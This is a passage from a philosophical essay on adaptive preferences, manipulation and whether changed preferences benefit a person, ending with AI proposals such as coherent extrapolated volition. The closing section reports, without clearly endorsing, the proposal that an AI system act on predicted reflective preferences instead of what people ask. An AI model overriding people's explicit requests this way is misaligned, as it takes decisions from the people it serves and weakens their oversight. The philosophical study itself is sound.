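Adaptation can also help people. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) describes a man who strongly wants to be taller. He can't change his height, so he would be much better off if he could come to like it. Yu's other example is someone who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent. Trying would bring her poverty and low self-esteem, whereas she would be happy and successful as an engineer. She seems to have a good reason to try to want that career instead.

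Elster allowed for something similar by distinguishing adaptation that happens without a person's knowledge from deliberate efforts to shape one's own character, such as those of a Stoic who trains himself to want only what is within his power. But deliberate changes are not always for the better, and people can adjust well without planning to. Someone who loses the use of her legs may gradually come to care less about hiking and more about chess without deciding to.

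"In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (Bruckner 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. If the chess player endorses her preference for chess, the test supports it even if an outsider insists that she must secretly long to hike. The test works less well if deprivation has also lowered the standards by which a person reflects. A woman who grew up believing that wives should eat last may want little food because of that belief, and may approve of wanting little for the same reason.

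In "Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?" (2017), Rosa Terlazzo suggests that whether adapting makes a person better off can depend on whether we consider her before or after the change. If adapting has transformed her, what she now wants may be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted. The same adaptation may still have been bad for the person she was before, who would have done better with other preferences. This helps explain why we might work hard to keep a girl from growing up expecting little, yet hesitate to disrupt her grandmother's settled life.

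### What an ideal self would correct

An idealised-preference account handles some of these cases easily. If the fox merely believes the grapes are sour, his ideal self knows they are sweet and wants them. Nussbaum's villagers had false beliefs about their health, and their ideal selves would want clean water. A worker may have stopped wanting promotion because she thinks people like her never get it, or that the job would be dull. Her ideal self would correct either belief if it were false.

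But the fox might have lost his taste for grapes altogether. His ideal self could know exactly how sweet they are, and that he used to love them, and still not want any. A woman who left school at eleven to look after her brothers may now have no interest in learning. If she has never found out what it is like to follow an argument or read a novel, her ideal self will have those experiences, and they could change her mind. But if the years at home changed what she cares about for its own sake, more information may leave her preference as it is. Learning where the preference came from won't change it either, unless she already objects to preferences with that kind of history.

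Information about wider options can also fail to help because those options remain closed. Railton's ideal self asks what to want in the actual person's position. If the grapes are permanently out of reach, an ideal fox who wished the actual fox well might advise him to forget them. This is good advice, since adapting may be the best he can do in his situation, but it doesn't show that a fox who has forgotten the grapes is as well off as one who can eat them. To find out whether having few options has made someone worse off, we have to ask what she would want if she were well informed and the other options were open to her.

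Sometimes we can test this by making the missing option available. Elster points out that a preference formed by adaptation tends to reverse when the constraint is removed, whereas one based on learning about both alternatives does not. If the woman eagerly joins a free evening class, her earlier lack of interest was probably adaptive. If she doesn't, she may never have wanted to study, or the adaptation may have gone too deep to reverse.

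### Comparing an artist with a banker

When a changed preference survives better information, we have to compare how well off the person is with each set of preferences. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* defines a person's "preference type" as everything that determines how she would rank her possible situations and preferences after ideal reflection. Her limited preferences rank situations assuming her type stays the same, while her extended preferences also rank having one type against having another.

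The distinction matters because some changes in taste are harmless. Suppose a woman who cares only about pleasure now prefers fish to steak, but will prefer steak by her birthday. Her limited preferences change, but her extended preferences don't, because she has always ranked every combination of meals and tastes by how much pleasure it would give her. We can agree with her that steak will be better on her birthday.

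Voorhoeve's main example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve scores each outcome from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst outcome and 1 the best, as judged by someone with a given set of preferences. The artist gives his present life 0.8, which means he would be equally happy with a gamble that had an 80 per cent chance of his best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of his worst. He gives the contented banker's life only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would give it 1.

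If we judge each life by the preferences the artist would have while leading it, as the diagonal rule does, the conversion raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. He would much rather stay an artist, but by this measure, resources that help him do so benefit him less than resources that turn him into a banker. If we use his present preferences, the conversion lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But then we would still have to call him badly off years later, when he no longer has those preferences, and say that turning him back into an artist against his wishes would benefit him. Voorhoeve also rejects averaging a person's preferences over time, because it implies that a man who spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker would benefit from evening classes to revive his love of art, even if he now saw no value in them.

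Another weakness of the first method is that it treats the best outcome for every type as equally good. A score of 1 means that the banker has everything he wants, but it doesn't measure how much good that does him. Someone who wanted only a chair and a cup of tea would also score 1 if they had both.

The artist and the banker might disagree even if both were fully informed. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) attribute to the economist John Harsanyi the view that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. They argue that this is false if being informed and rational has its usual, undemanding meaning. They also doubt that extended preferences are a good basis for comparing people's well-being. A theory that uses them will override people's preferences about their own lives or leave a great many comparisons unanswered,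 unless it has other unattractive commitments.

### Should you welcome easier tastes?

If a person's good were the degree to which her preferences are satisfied, she should be glad to swap them for ones that are easier to satisfy. Voorhoeve replies that someone who ranked her possible preferences only by how easy they are to satisfy could not be committed to anything. Loving a partner, for example, involves wanting to go on loving him and taking steps to keep doing so. A woman who would gladly stop caring about her husband if a less demanding one were available does not love him in the ordinary way.

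This explains why the artist can refuse to become a banker while Yu's short man should gladly give up wanting to be tall. The artist values his love of art and wants to keep it, whereas the short man gets nothing from his wish and would probably be relieved to lose it. We can judge from their extended preferences which conversion to welcome, at least before it happens, but a conversion may change those preferences too.

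*The Desire Machine* imagines a device that makes you want everything that actually happens. If it is better to acquire a desire to take up woodworking than a desire to go to Mars because the first is easier to fulfil, it is better still to acquire a desire that is already fulfilled. By this reasoning, you should enter the machine, although you would come out with no wish to change anything, including the injustice in the world.

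We could require new desires to be a coherent extension of the old ones. This rules out the machine, but it also wrongly rules out growing up, since an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of those he had at five. *The Desire Machine* instead proposes that a fulfilled desire does a person more good the more fitting it is, which means the more its object deserves to be desired. What is fitting can vary between individuals, as dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. But the standard doesn't come from the person's own attitudes, so anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that a person's idealised preferences alone make things good for her. Voorhoeve also abandons idealised-preference accounts, suggesting that we measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, including the conditions that allow them to keep or develop the values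 they want.

### Replacing the people and things someone loves

We may be able to resist these conversions without an outside standard by looking more carefully at what the person already wants. Yu discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take her final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. It seems she should take the tests, even though her desire would be satisfied either way.

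Yu suggests that Faith also has desires that the example doesn't mention, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep her ambitions has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut scores 5 + 3 = 8, and taking the pill scores 5 - 3 = 2. If the pill also gave her a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, taking it would score 5, which is still less than 8. If that new desire had a strength of 6, both options would score 8. Yu accepts this result as a minor drawback, and suggests that Faith might still have other reasons to refuse, such as self-respect.

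St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, thinks this consequence is unacceptable. In a case adapted from Richard Arneson, a man loves his spouse, his friends, his work in philosophy, and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of them and spend his life happily reading about science. His beliefs would be accurate, and his lifetime satisfaction would rise even after subtracting every loss, including the frustration of any hidden desires. St. Jules argues that if the man prefers not to take the pill, taking it could still be worse for him. The new desires would exist only because of the pill, so they should not outweigh the attachments he has now and would otherwise keep.

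Heathwood takes the opposite view of a similar case. A billionaire offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he would refuse it and does not think refusing is irrational. It is a little odd to say that someone has no good self-interested reason to keep his family, and St. Jules's view does not imply this.

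One objection St. Jules considers is that people are often wrong about their own good, especially when they neglect what they will want later. St. Jules replies that a person who ignores his old age neglects desires he will have anyway, but if the man refuses the pill, nobody will ever have the desires he is supposed to be neglecting.

Another objection is that forcing the pill on him would be wrong only because it tampers with him against his will, not because it would be bad for him. St. Jules finds it strange that a rule meant to protect someone would require us to deny them a benefit. The rule also might not give us any reason to stop somebody else from drugging him. St. Jules agrees that ignoring people's consent usually damages trust and turns out badly, but denies that this fully explains why forcing the pill on him would be wrong.

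Someone might also say that the two lives are too different to compare. In that case, as Arneson says, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident, and it would be hard to explain why we should have stopped him. St. Jules answers the complaint that the example is far-fetched by saying that it may become possible to reprogram artificial minds in this way.

The commenter Richard Chappell offers a different explanation. He says that the more we change a man's values, the less the future person is him, so the pill benefits him only if the gain makes up for this loss. St. Jules replies that a person can lose his most important attachment, as when he falls out of love, without becoming someone else entirely.

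A harder objection concerns St. Jules's underlying principle that we should treat people as they would have us treat them. Another commenter asks which of a person's preferences this refers to. If it means his present ones, we should ignore changes we know will happen naturally. If it means the ones he will have if we do nothing, we have no reason to warn a man who is about to swallow the pill by mistake, because he will soon be glad he did. St. Jules admits doubts about the principle but still thinks creating new preferences differs from neglecting ones that will exist anyway.

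That difference is important, but it can't be right to give created preferences no weight. A couple's love for their child will exist only if they have one, and a boy who has never heard a cello may come to love playing it only if someone gives him lessons. St. Jules would say that the boy is already disposed to enjoy the music, and that the lessons also serve his existing interest in a happy life. This is plausible for the cello, and his ideal self, knowing how it would sound to him, could want him to have the lessons. It is less plausible that people are already disposed towards every love worth acquiring. St. Jules also describes a compromise on which satisfying new preferences counts, but must outweigh the losses to old ones by some margin, and rejects it as still imposing too much on the person. The compromise would allow the couple to gain from loving their child while protecting the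 man's marriage from a pill that would make him only slightly more satisfied. But someone would have to set the margin, and the man would want it much higher before taking the pill than after.

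## Telling manipulation from learning and persuasion

A cello teacher and Vera's surgeon can each make someone love something she did not love before. Most people trust the teacher's method and distrust the surgeon's. If we could explain why, we might be able to tell from how a person acquired a new preference whether it should count towards her good.

The bad methods are usually called manipulation, which means influence on a person's attitudes or choices that is illegitimate because of how it works. Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence illegitimate.

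### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case in which Irving has tried and failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing what he wants. He might then charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. We would probably call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

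One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would do this if they worked as well as people imagine, which they almost certainly don't. But Tonya can think about everything Irving does, so a definition modelled on hypnosis would leave out all his tactics. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers many ordinary tricks but leaves out most nagging, because people usually notice it. If we include every influence that isn't rational, we have to count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body as manipulation, and even dressing smartly for an interview.

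Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. But a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, so nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her.

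Some philosophers simply count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Noggle now argues that both work by inducing a mistake, because people who give in to manipulative pressure choose against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will fit every case, and that we call an influence manipulation to the extent that it resembles operating a machine.

An idealised-preference account most easily handles manipulation that works through a false belief. Othello's ideal self knows that Desdemona is faithful and has no wish to harm her. The account also handles pressure fairly easily when the pressure changes what someone does but not her preferences. It has more difficulty when an influence gives someone a new fundamental preference without a false belief. Noggle's earlier account would count this as manipulation if the new desire fell short of the norms for desires. But an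 idealised-preference account has no norms for desires apart from the preferences of the ideal self, and the influence may have changed those too.

A preference change can raise doubts about benefit even when nobody has manipulated the person. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, discusses Jane, who has devoted her life to relieving poverty. During an operation, a surgeon secretly gives her miserly desires and a wish to have them. Jane might also have changed the same way by passing through a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle. Nobody would have manipulated her, but we would have the same doubts about whether hoarding her money was now good for her. To judge benefit, we therefore need a test that looks at what happened to the person, regardless of anyone's intentions.

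### Five influences to judge

Carlsmith gives two cases that are hard to classify. In the first, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would then think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. In the second, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward. It is the same kind of reward that travel, good food or love gives. Someone who now cares more about other things learns that the machine would change her too.

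It helps to compare these with easier cases. Suppose hypnosis works as films portray it, and a hypnotist gives Oscar a lasting passion for collecting stamps without asking him. Mina's parents send her to the village school, where she resists her reading lessons for a year but ends up loving books. She also grows attached to the village, as she would have to any village where her parents had settled. A good test should reject what the hypnotist did to Oscar and accept both of Mina's loves. It should also give a reason for whatever it implies about the novel and the machine.

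### Would anything else have worked as well?

Carlsmith considers testing whether an influence would have worked regardless of its content. If a fiery speaker could convince his audience of anything, their new convictions are evidence of his technique but not of the merits of what he said. Oscar's hypnosis fails this test because the hypnotist could just as easily have made him love beetles.

But Mina's attachment to her village fails as well, and so does most people's love of their families, since they would have loved other families if they had grown up in them. Her schooling is harder to classify. Children often come to love whatever their teachers praise, but Mina also loves books for what is in them.

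The egoist novel easily passes the test, because its effect depends on what it says, and a cookery book would not have had the same effect. But Carlsmith worries that some ideas might take people over because of their content. It is unclear whether the bliss machine passes. A strong enough reward might make someone value almost anything that came with it, but here she comes to value the bliss itself.

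We have good reason to distrust methods of changing factual beliefs that work whatever the content, because they would persuade us of falsehoods as readily as truths. Carlsmith points out that this reason does not apply to preferences if there is no independent truth about what a person should want.

### Asking the person beforehand

We could ask whether the person would have approved of the influence beforehand, had she known what it would do. Oscar would not have, and the altruist would refuse to open the novel. But this test also rules out any learning that a person's earlier preferences opposed. At five, Mina would have rejected reading lessons. The test is too permissive as well. A man who longs for certainty might join a sect with full knowledge of its methods, and whatever the sect taught him to want would then pass the test.

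Still, prior approval seems to matter. If Oscar had paid the hypnotist to make him enjoy exercise, most of us would see his new enthusiasm as partly his own doing.

### Why later gladness proves so little

Asking the person afterwards is even less informative. Oscar is delighted with his stamps, and the altruist who reads the novel will be grateful for it. An influence that changes someone's values can easily make her approve of it, just as some idealisation procedures lead the idealised person to approve of the procedure.

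Later gladness can mislead us even if nobody has tampered with it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with her choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she had, which looks like excellent reasoning.

She then imagines parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. They know that without it he will very likely become a happy deaf adult, whose deafness has shaped much of his character, interests and friendships. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone very different, so they will be glad they did not choose the implant. But they can predict that if they do choose it, they will be glad of that too. The same reasoning therefore supports both choosing the implant and not choosing it, so it must be mistaken in at least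 one of the two cases. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can likewise predict that she will love the child and be glad she did not wait.

Stevie's parents would be glad because they loved the particular person he had become, an attachment they don't have when they make the choice. Their gladness wouldn't be confused, because they would fully understand their situation. Harman sets aside cases in which gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible choices.

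In an example closer to the egoist novel, Harman considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. At present she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her more respectful and tougher, and she would come to value these changes. Harman denies that this gives her a good argument for joining.

She suggests that such reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably believes that she will later have a certain reasonable preference, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts, she should have that preference now. It resembles a principle about beliefs, on which we should treat our better-informed future selves as experts. But to apply it to the novel, the altruist would have to know whether becoming an egoist would make her worse at evaluating things, which is what she wanted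 a test to find out.

### Whether the preference has the right history

If approval of the result is unreliable, we could look at how the preference came about. Harry Frankfurt denied that this matters for moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits with the rest of his mind, "it makes no difference" how he came to have it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that conditioning could produce desires that fit together perfectly and all come from the manipulator. Requiring desires to fit together over a whole life doesn't help, because someone could manipulate a whole life just as coherently.

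Christman therefore looks at how each desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his conditions, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

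Oscar's passion for stamps fails this test, because he would have resisted if he had noticed what the hypnotist was doing. Mina's attachment to the village passes, because she had no wish to resist it. She resisted learning to read, however, so her love of books fails unless we discount what a five-year-old thinks. The result for the egoist novel depends on when the reader notices where the book is leading her. An altruist who knew from the first page would resist, but by the last chapter she would see no reason to.

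Mele looks instead at whether a change bypassed the person's capacities for rational control, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* recounts his comparison of Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself out of his qualms about cruelty. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists implanted Chuck's values in her overnight and erased her competing values.

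Bypassing alone cannot disqualify a preference because, as De Marco notes, we plausibly acquire many of our attitudes that way. Mele's current condition is much narrower. Roughly, a person is not responsible for an action if recent manipulation suddenly and radically replaced her values without her consent. The condition applies only if she was responsible for her old values and they ruled out even a desire to act in that way. She must also now be unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values.

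This condition covers Sally but not Mina, since a five-year-old has few settled values for a school to replace. But it also fails to cover Oscar's hypnosis, because a love of stamps is not a radical change, or a sect that raises a child from birth. Mele does not intend it to decide every case, and he is asking whether people are morally responsible for what they do, not what is good for them. Sally may not be to blame for acting on Chuck's values, but that doesn't settle whether she benefits from satisfying them.

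A history test can also miss preferences that a manipulator has removed. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, argues that existing views need revision for this reason. If someone erased a woman's affection for her brother and left her love of money untouched, all her remaining preferences would have a faultless history. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy concerns how a person keeps a preference as well as how they acquired it. A man might adopt a religion freely but keep it only because his community never lets him consider anything else.

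### How far she steered the change herself

Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about, regardless of how good the new values are. Ammann suggests that it depends largely on how much the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

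Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because an algorithm keeps recommending them, and becomes obsessed. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult exploited Elsa's psychology to stop her from changing course. Finley's case is ambiguous because the platform may encourage compulsive watching and is designed with its owner's profits in mind, but it has much less control over Finley than the cult has over Elsa.

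This test rules out Oscar's hypnosis and allows the egoist novel, since a reader can put the book down at any point. The bliss machine is a less clear case, because someone might enter freely and then find the reward too strong to leave. The test works least well for childhood, since Mina did not choose her school or her village and could not have left either. Ammann presents the proposal as a starting point and plans to test it against cases in parenting and education.

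Being able to stop a change partway is not always an advantage. A commenter compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous. If a person wants to reach the other side, and would still want to after much more reflection, it seems fussy to object that she couldn't turn back halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument but doubts that each of us has a single set of reflective wishes. Ammann would rather miss some good changes than risk something much worse by dropping the requirement that people be able to stop.

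### Working towards a value not yet in view

Daniel's weeks of listening are an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. Callard's example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing the food they had cooked seemed to her a failure of hospitality. She already valued hospitality, so she knew exactly what she would gain by learning to enjoy meat. Her example of aspiration is her doctorate in Classics, which she began with only a vague idea that such a life would be fulfilling. She worked through thousands of pages of translation to find out what was valuable about it.

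People like this seem to be models of legitimate change, but idealising their preferences may not produce the values they are working towards. Callard calls their reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a value the person only partly grasps so far. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that we cannot reach these reasons by rationally extrapolating from someone's current desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values she already has. According to *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard's book on aspiration, an aspirant's values depend on those of the person she is trying to become. An idealiser could reply that full information includes knowing what it is like to love Classics. But an ideal self who knew this might already have undergone the change we wanted it to assess.

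Callard may make aspirants seem more mysterious than they are. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of her book, objects that they seem to have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If Daniel enjoyed an occasional tune from the start, or wanted to share his friend's pleasure, his earlier desires explain more of his progress than Callard allows. An ideal self could then build on those desires.

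Aspiration also can't serve as a test of which changes are good for people. Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better, and holds that her distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. A recruit to Elsa's cult might have a dim idea of enlightenment and strive for years to grasp it. We would have to know whether he was changing for the better before we could decide whether he was an aspirant.

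### Comparing the tests

The table applies each test to the five influences, assuming that neither the altruist nor the user of the machine knows at the start what will happen to her. "Accepts" means only that the test gives us no reason to discount the new preference.

| Test | Egoist novel | Bliss machine | Oscar's hypnosis | Mina's schooling | Mina's village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content made a difference | Accepts | Unclear | Rejects | Unclear | Rejects, wrongly |
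| The person would have approved beforehand | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, wrongly | No verdict, as a baby has no view |
| The person approves afterwards | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts | Accepts |
| Christman's history test | Depends on when she pays attention | Unclear, as the reward may inhibit reflection | Rejects | Rejects, wrongly, if a child's resistance counts | Accepts |
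| Mele's history test | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts | Accepts |
| The person directed the change | Accepts | Unclear | Rejects | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, wrongly |

Christman's test comes closest, because it handles Oscar and both of Mina's loves correctly if we discount her resistance to reading lessons. But we need a reason to discount it. Adults also resist things they later value, and a man who holds out against a sect for a year before giving in looks rather like Mina. We might say that she would have welcomed the lessons if she had been wiser, but that relies on the preferences of an ideal self. Or we might say that reading gave her more control over her life, whereas the sect took control away from the man, but that relies on the value of controlling one's own life, whether or not the person wants to.

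### A surgeon who anticipates the test

Any test an idealised-preference account uses seems to face the same choice. Suppose we count a new preference unless the person's ideal self would object to how she acquired it. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman use a condition like this, based on Christman's work, to decide whether someone is fully responsible for her actions. They ask whether she would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how it arose, at length, in a variety of conditions and without distortion. If Jane learned about the surgeon, she might well feel that her miserliness was not really hers.

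A thorough surgeon would prepare for this by making Jane unable to reject her miserliness, whatever she discovered. Sharp and Wasserman reply that she would then have lost the capacity for adequate reflection. So De Marco describes a subtler operation on a woman called Sadie. She can still reject her new desires and still somewhat dislikes how she acquired them, but the surgeon has weakened this dislike so that it would not lead her to disown them. If her dislike of secret surgery once had a strength of 7 and her attachment to her money has a strength of 5, the surgeon need only reduce the dislike to 4. Sadie can now reflect as well as someone who became a miser without anyone's intervention, so only her history gives us a reason to discount her preferences.

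We could exclude every desire that arose in certain ways, whatever Sadie or her ideal self thinks about it. The surgeon couldn't evade this test by changing Sadie's attitudes, because that wouldn't change how her desires arose. But an idealised-preference account is supposed to derive a person's good from what she would want, and this test adds the value of autonomy, or governing oneself, from a source other than her preferences.

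The addition matters when someone doesn't share that value. Christman argues that for any process that seems to undermine autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. In one version of his case, Oscar pays a hypnotist to make him love exercise. If the test excludes all hypnosis, his love of exercise doesn't count, even though he wanted it beforehand and is glad of it now. If we exempt him because he consented, we are relying on his preferences again, and a cleverer hypnotist could have changed those first.

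Accounts of autonomy differ in a similar way. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes some that allow an autonomous person to have any values, provided she accepts them on her own. Others require her to be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones, so holding values that clearly damage her own fulfilment can be a sign that she lacks autonomy. An idealiser can't use the second kind to define a person's good, because we would already have to know what fulfils her.

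### Starting from the person before the influence

One reply is to idealise the person as she was before anyone interfered. Jane's and Sadie's ideal selves would then be based on the generous women who entered the hospital, before the surgeon could prepare them for the test. This works well for sudden changes to adults with settled preferences.

For gradual influences, it is hard to know how far back to go. Going back before every influence takes us to infancy, while going back only before the manipulative ones requires a way to recognise them, which the test was meant to provide. Someone whom a sect has raised from birth has no earlier self to consult. And if Sadie has lived contentedly as a miser for forty years, we should not judge her by her old preferences, just as we should not judge Voorhoeve's contented banker by those of the artist he used to be. That would be preference lock-in,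 which means holding a person to the preferences she had at one time and ignoring legitimate changes since. Perhaps her values have become her own over the years, but then we need to say how long that takes and why.

### Counting autonomy separately

We might instead let the new preferences count but treat autonomy as a separate good that manipulation damages. A manipulated person could then be worse off in one way and better off in another. This fits an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at reflecting critically on herself. She seems to have gained overall, and may even have become more autonomous.

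But if autonomy is one good among others, a large enough gain can outweigh its loss. By the diagonal rule, Vera's surgery raised her score from -20 to 20. If losing control over her own values lowers her score by 15, she is still 25 better off. The loss would have to exceed 40 to make the surgery bad for her, and a surgeon who could make her enthusiastic enough could outweigh any fixed loss. If autonomy benefits only people who want it, the surgeon can also avoid the loss by removing her wish for it. Otherwise, idealised preferences are no longer the only thing that makes something good for a person.

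Hybrid theorists accept this openly. They might hold that something benefits a person only if she wants it on reflection and her preference also meets a further standard, such as being autonomous or having a worthwhile object. Satisfying a preference that fails the standard would then not benefit Vera, however enthusiastic she is. But this is too strict about what happens afterwards, because Oscar would now benefit from a stamp album, just as Vera would from a garden.

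A better hybrid would apply the further standard only when we ask whether acquiring the preference made someone better off. After that, it would count the preference's satisfaction in the normal way. This gives sensible verdicts, but anyone who adopts it has to defend the standard on its own merits.

### Accepting that manipulation can benefit

The remaining option is to accept that a thorough manipulator can benefit his victim. We can still say that he wrongs her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few, if any, philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, and many would object to a benevolent manipulator. Accepting this option also means we don't have to distinguish the surgeon from the parents, teachers and villages that shape people without asking them.

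The difficulty comes when someone asks for advice. If Vera's sister were considering the same surgery, we would have to tell her that it would be very good for her. We couldn't warn her that it would violate her autonomy, because she would be choosing it herself.

Carlsmith would put more weight on the altruist's choice. He thinks what a person would come to value is just another fact about her, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. The altruist can predict exactly what the novel would do to her, and how grateful she would be, and still decide not to read it. Choosing for herself may be the best she can do, but it doesn't help a friend who is wondering whether the novel would be a good present for her.

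## Predicting what a person would want after reflection

The altruist's friend can only guess what she would think of the novel after years of reflection. Some AI researchers have proposed that a powerful AI system could predict this much better, and that it should act on its predictions instead of simply doing what people ask. People's requests often rest on mistakes, and an obedient system would give Williams's man the petrol he mistakes for gin if he asked for it.

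Muehlhauser and crazy88 treat the predicted preferences as evidence of what is valuable to someone. A prediction only has to be accurate enough for the system to produce a good outcome, whereas a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, so some objections that would refute the definition don't rule out using the prediction. The designer's task is harder than the philosopher's in one respect, because the designer has to specify the idealisation procedure precisely enough for a computer to approximate it. Yudkowsky, commenting on their post, compares this to chess, where it is no use telling a program to make good moves, but a program that can recognise a won position can search for moves that lead to one.

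### Fred and the diamond

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI system should act on what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. Knowing more would correct false beliefs like Fred's. Thinking faster would help people find better means to their ends, such as a way to reach a banana without an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Maturing together would expose them to other people's influence, which matters because someone who made all her decisions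 alone in a padded cell would not turn out as she will in real life.

Becoming more like the people we wish we were can also change fundamental preferences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would exclude the murder from Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he hated Steve less. The system would also take into account whether Fred wants a given desire to count. This gives higher-order preferences an authority that seemed doubtful in the case of the man who wishes he didn't love music.

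Yudkowsky describes several ways a prediction can be a poor basis for action. It has "spread" if the person might end up wanting quite different things, as Ines might with her two jobs. It has "muddle" if her wishes contradict each other, as with Bykvist's unmarried man, who would prefer whichever option he had rejected. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now.

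The more of these a prediction has, the more reluctant the system should be to act on it, especially when acting means causing something rather than preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When a prediction is too chaotic, the system should leave people's options open, or stop and call a programmer.

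This is sensible when waiting does little harm. But the observatory will not keep its post open for Ines forever, and if someone else gets it while the system waits, she will no longer have the choice.

Yudkowsky recommends much more restraint between people. A friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because we predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. He would allow an AI system to go further, but intends his procedure only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace. He concedes that the programmers have to choose the first version, and that different first versions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. Someone who wants to know which job would be better for Ines can't accept it so easily, because different end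 points might favour different jobs.

### One person's extrapolated wishes

A system may have to extrapolate the wishes of individuals before it can extrapolate those of humankind. crazy88 and Muehlhauser therefore test a one-person version against Sobel's objections to ideal advisers. They proposed the parliament in response to the objections about conflicting selves and amnesia.

It does less to answer Sobel's remaining objection, that an ideal self used to near-perfection might think the actual person's life so limited that she would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives if we imagined living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky replies that such a judgment probably comes from treating the ordinary life as a loss. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, which makes their preferences inconsistent. A system would have to remove this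 inconsistency anyway, and could also give the ideal self an accurate account of how the actual person experiences her life.

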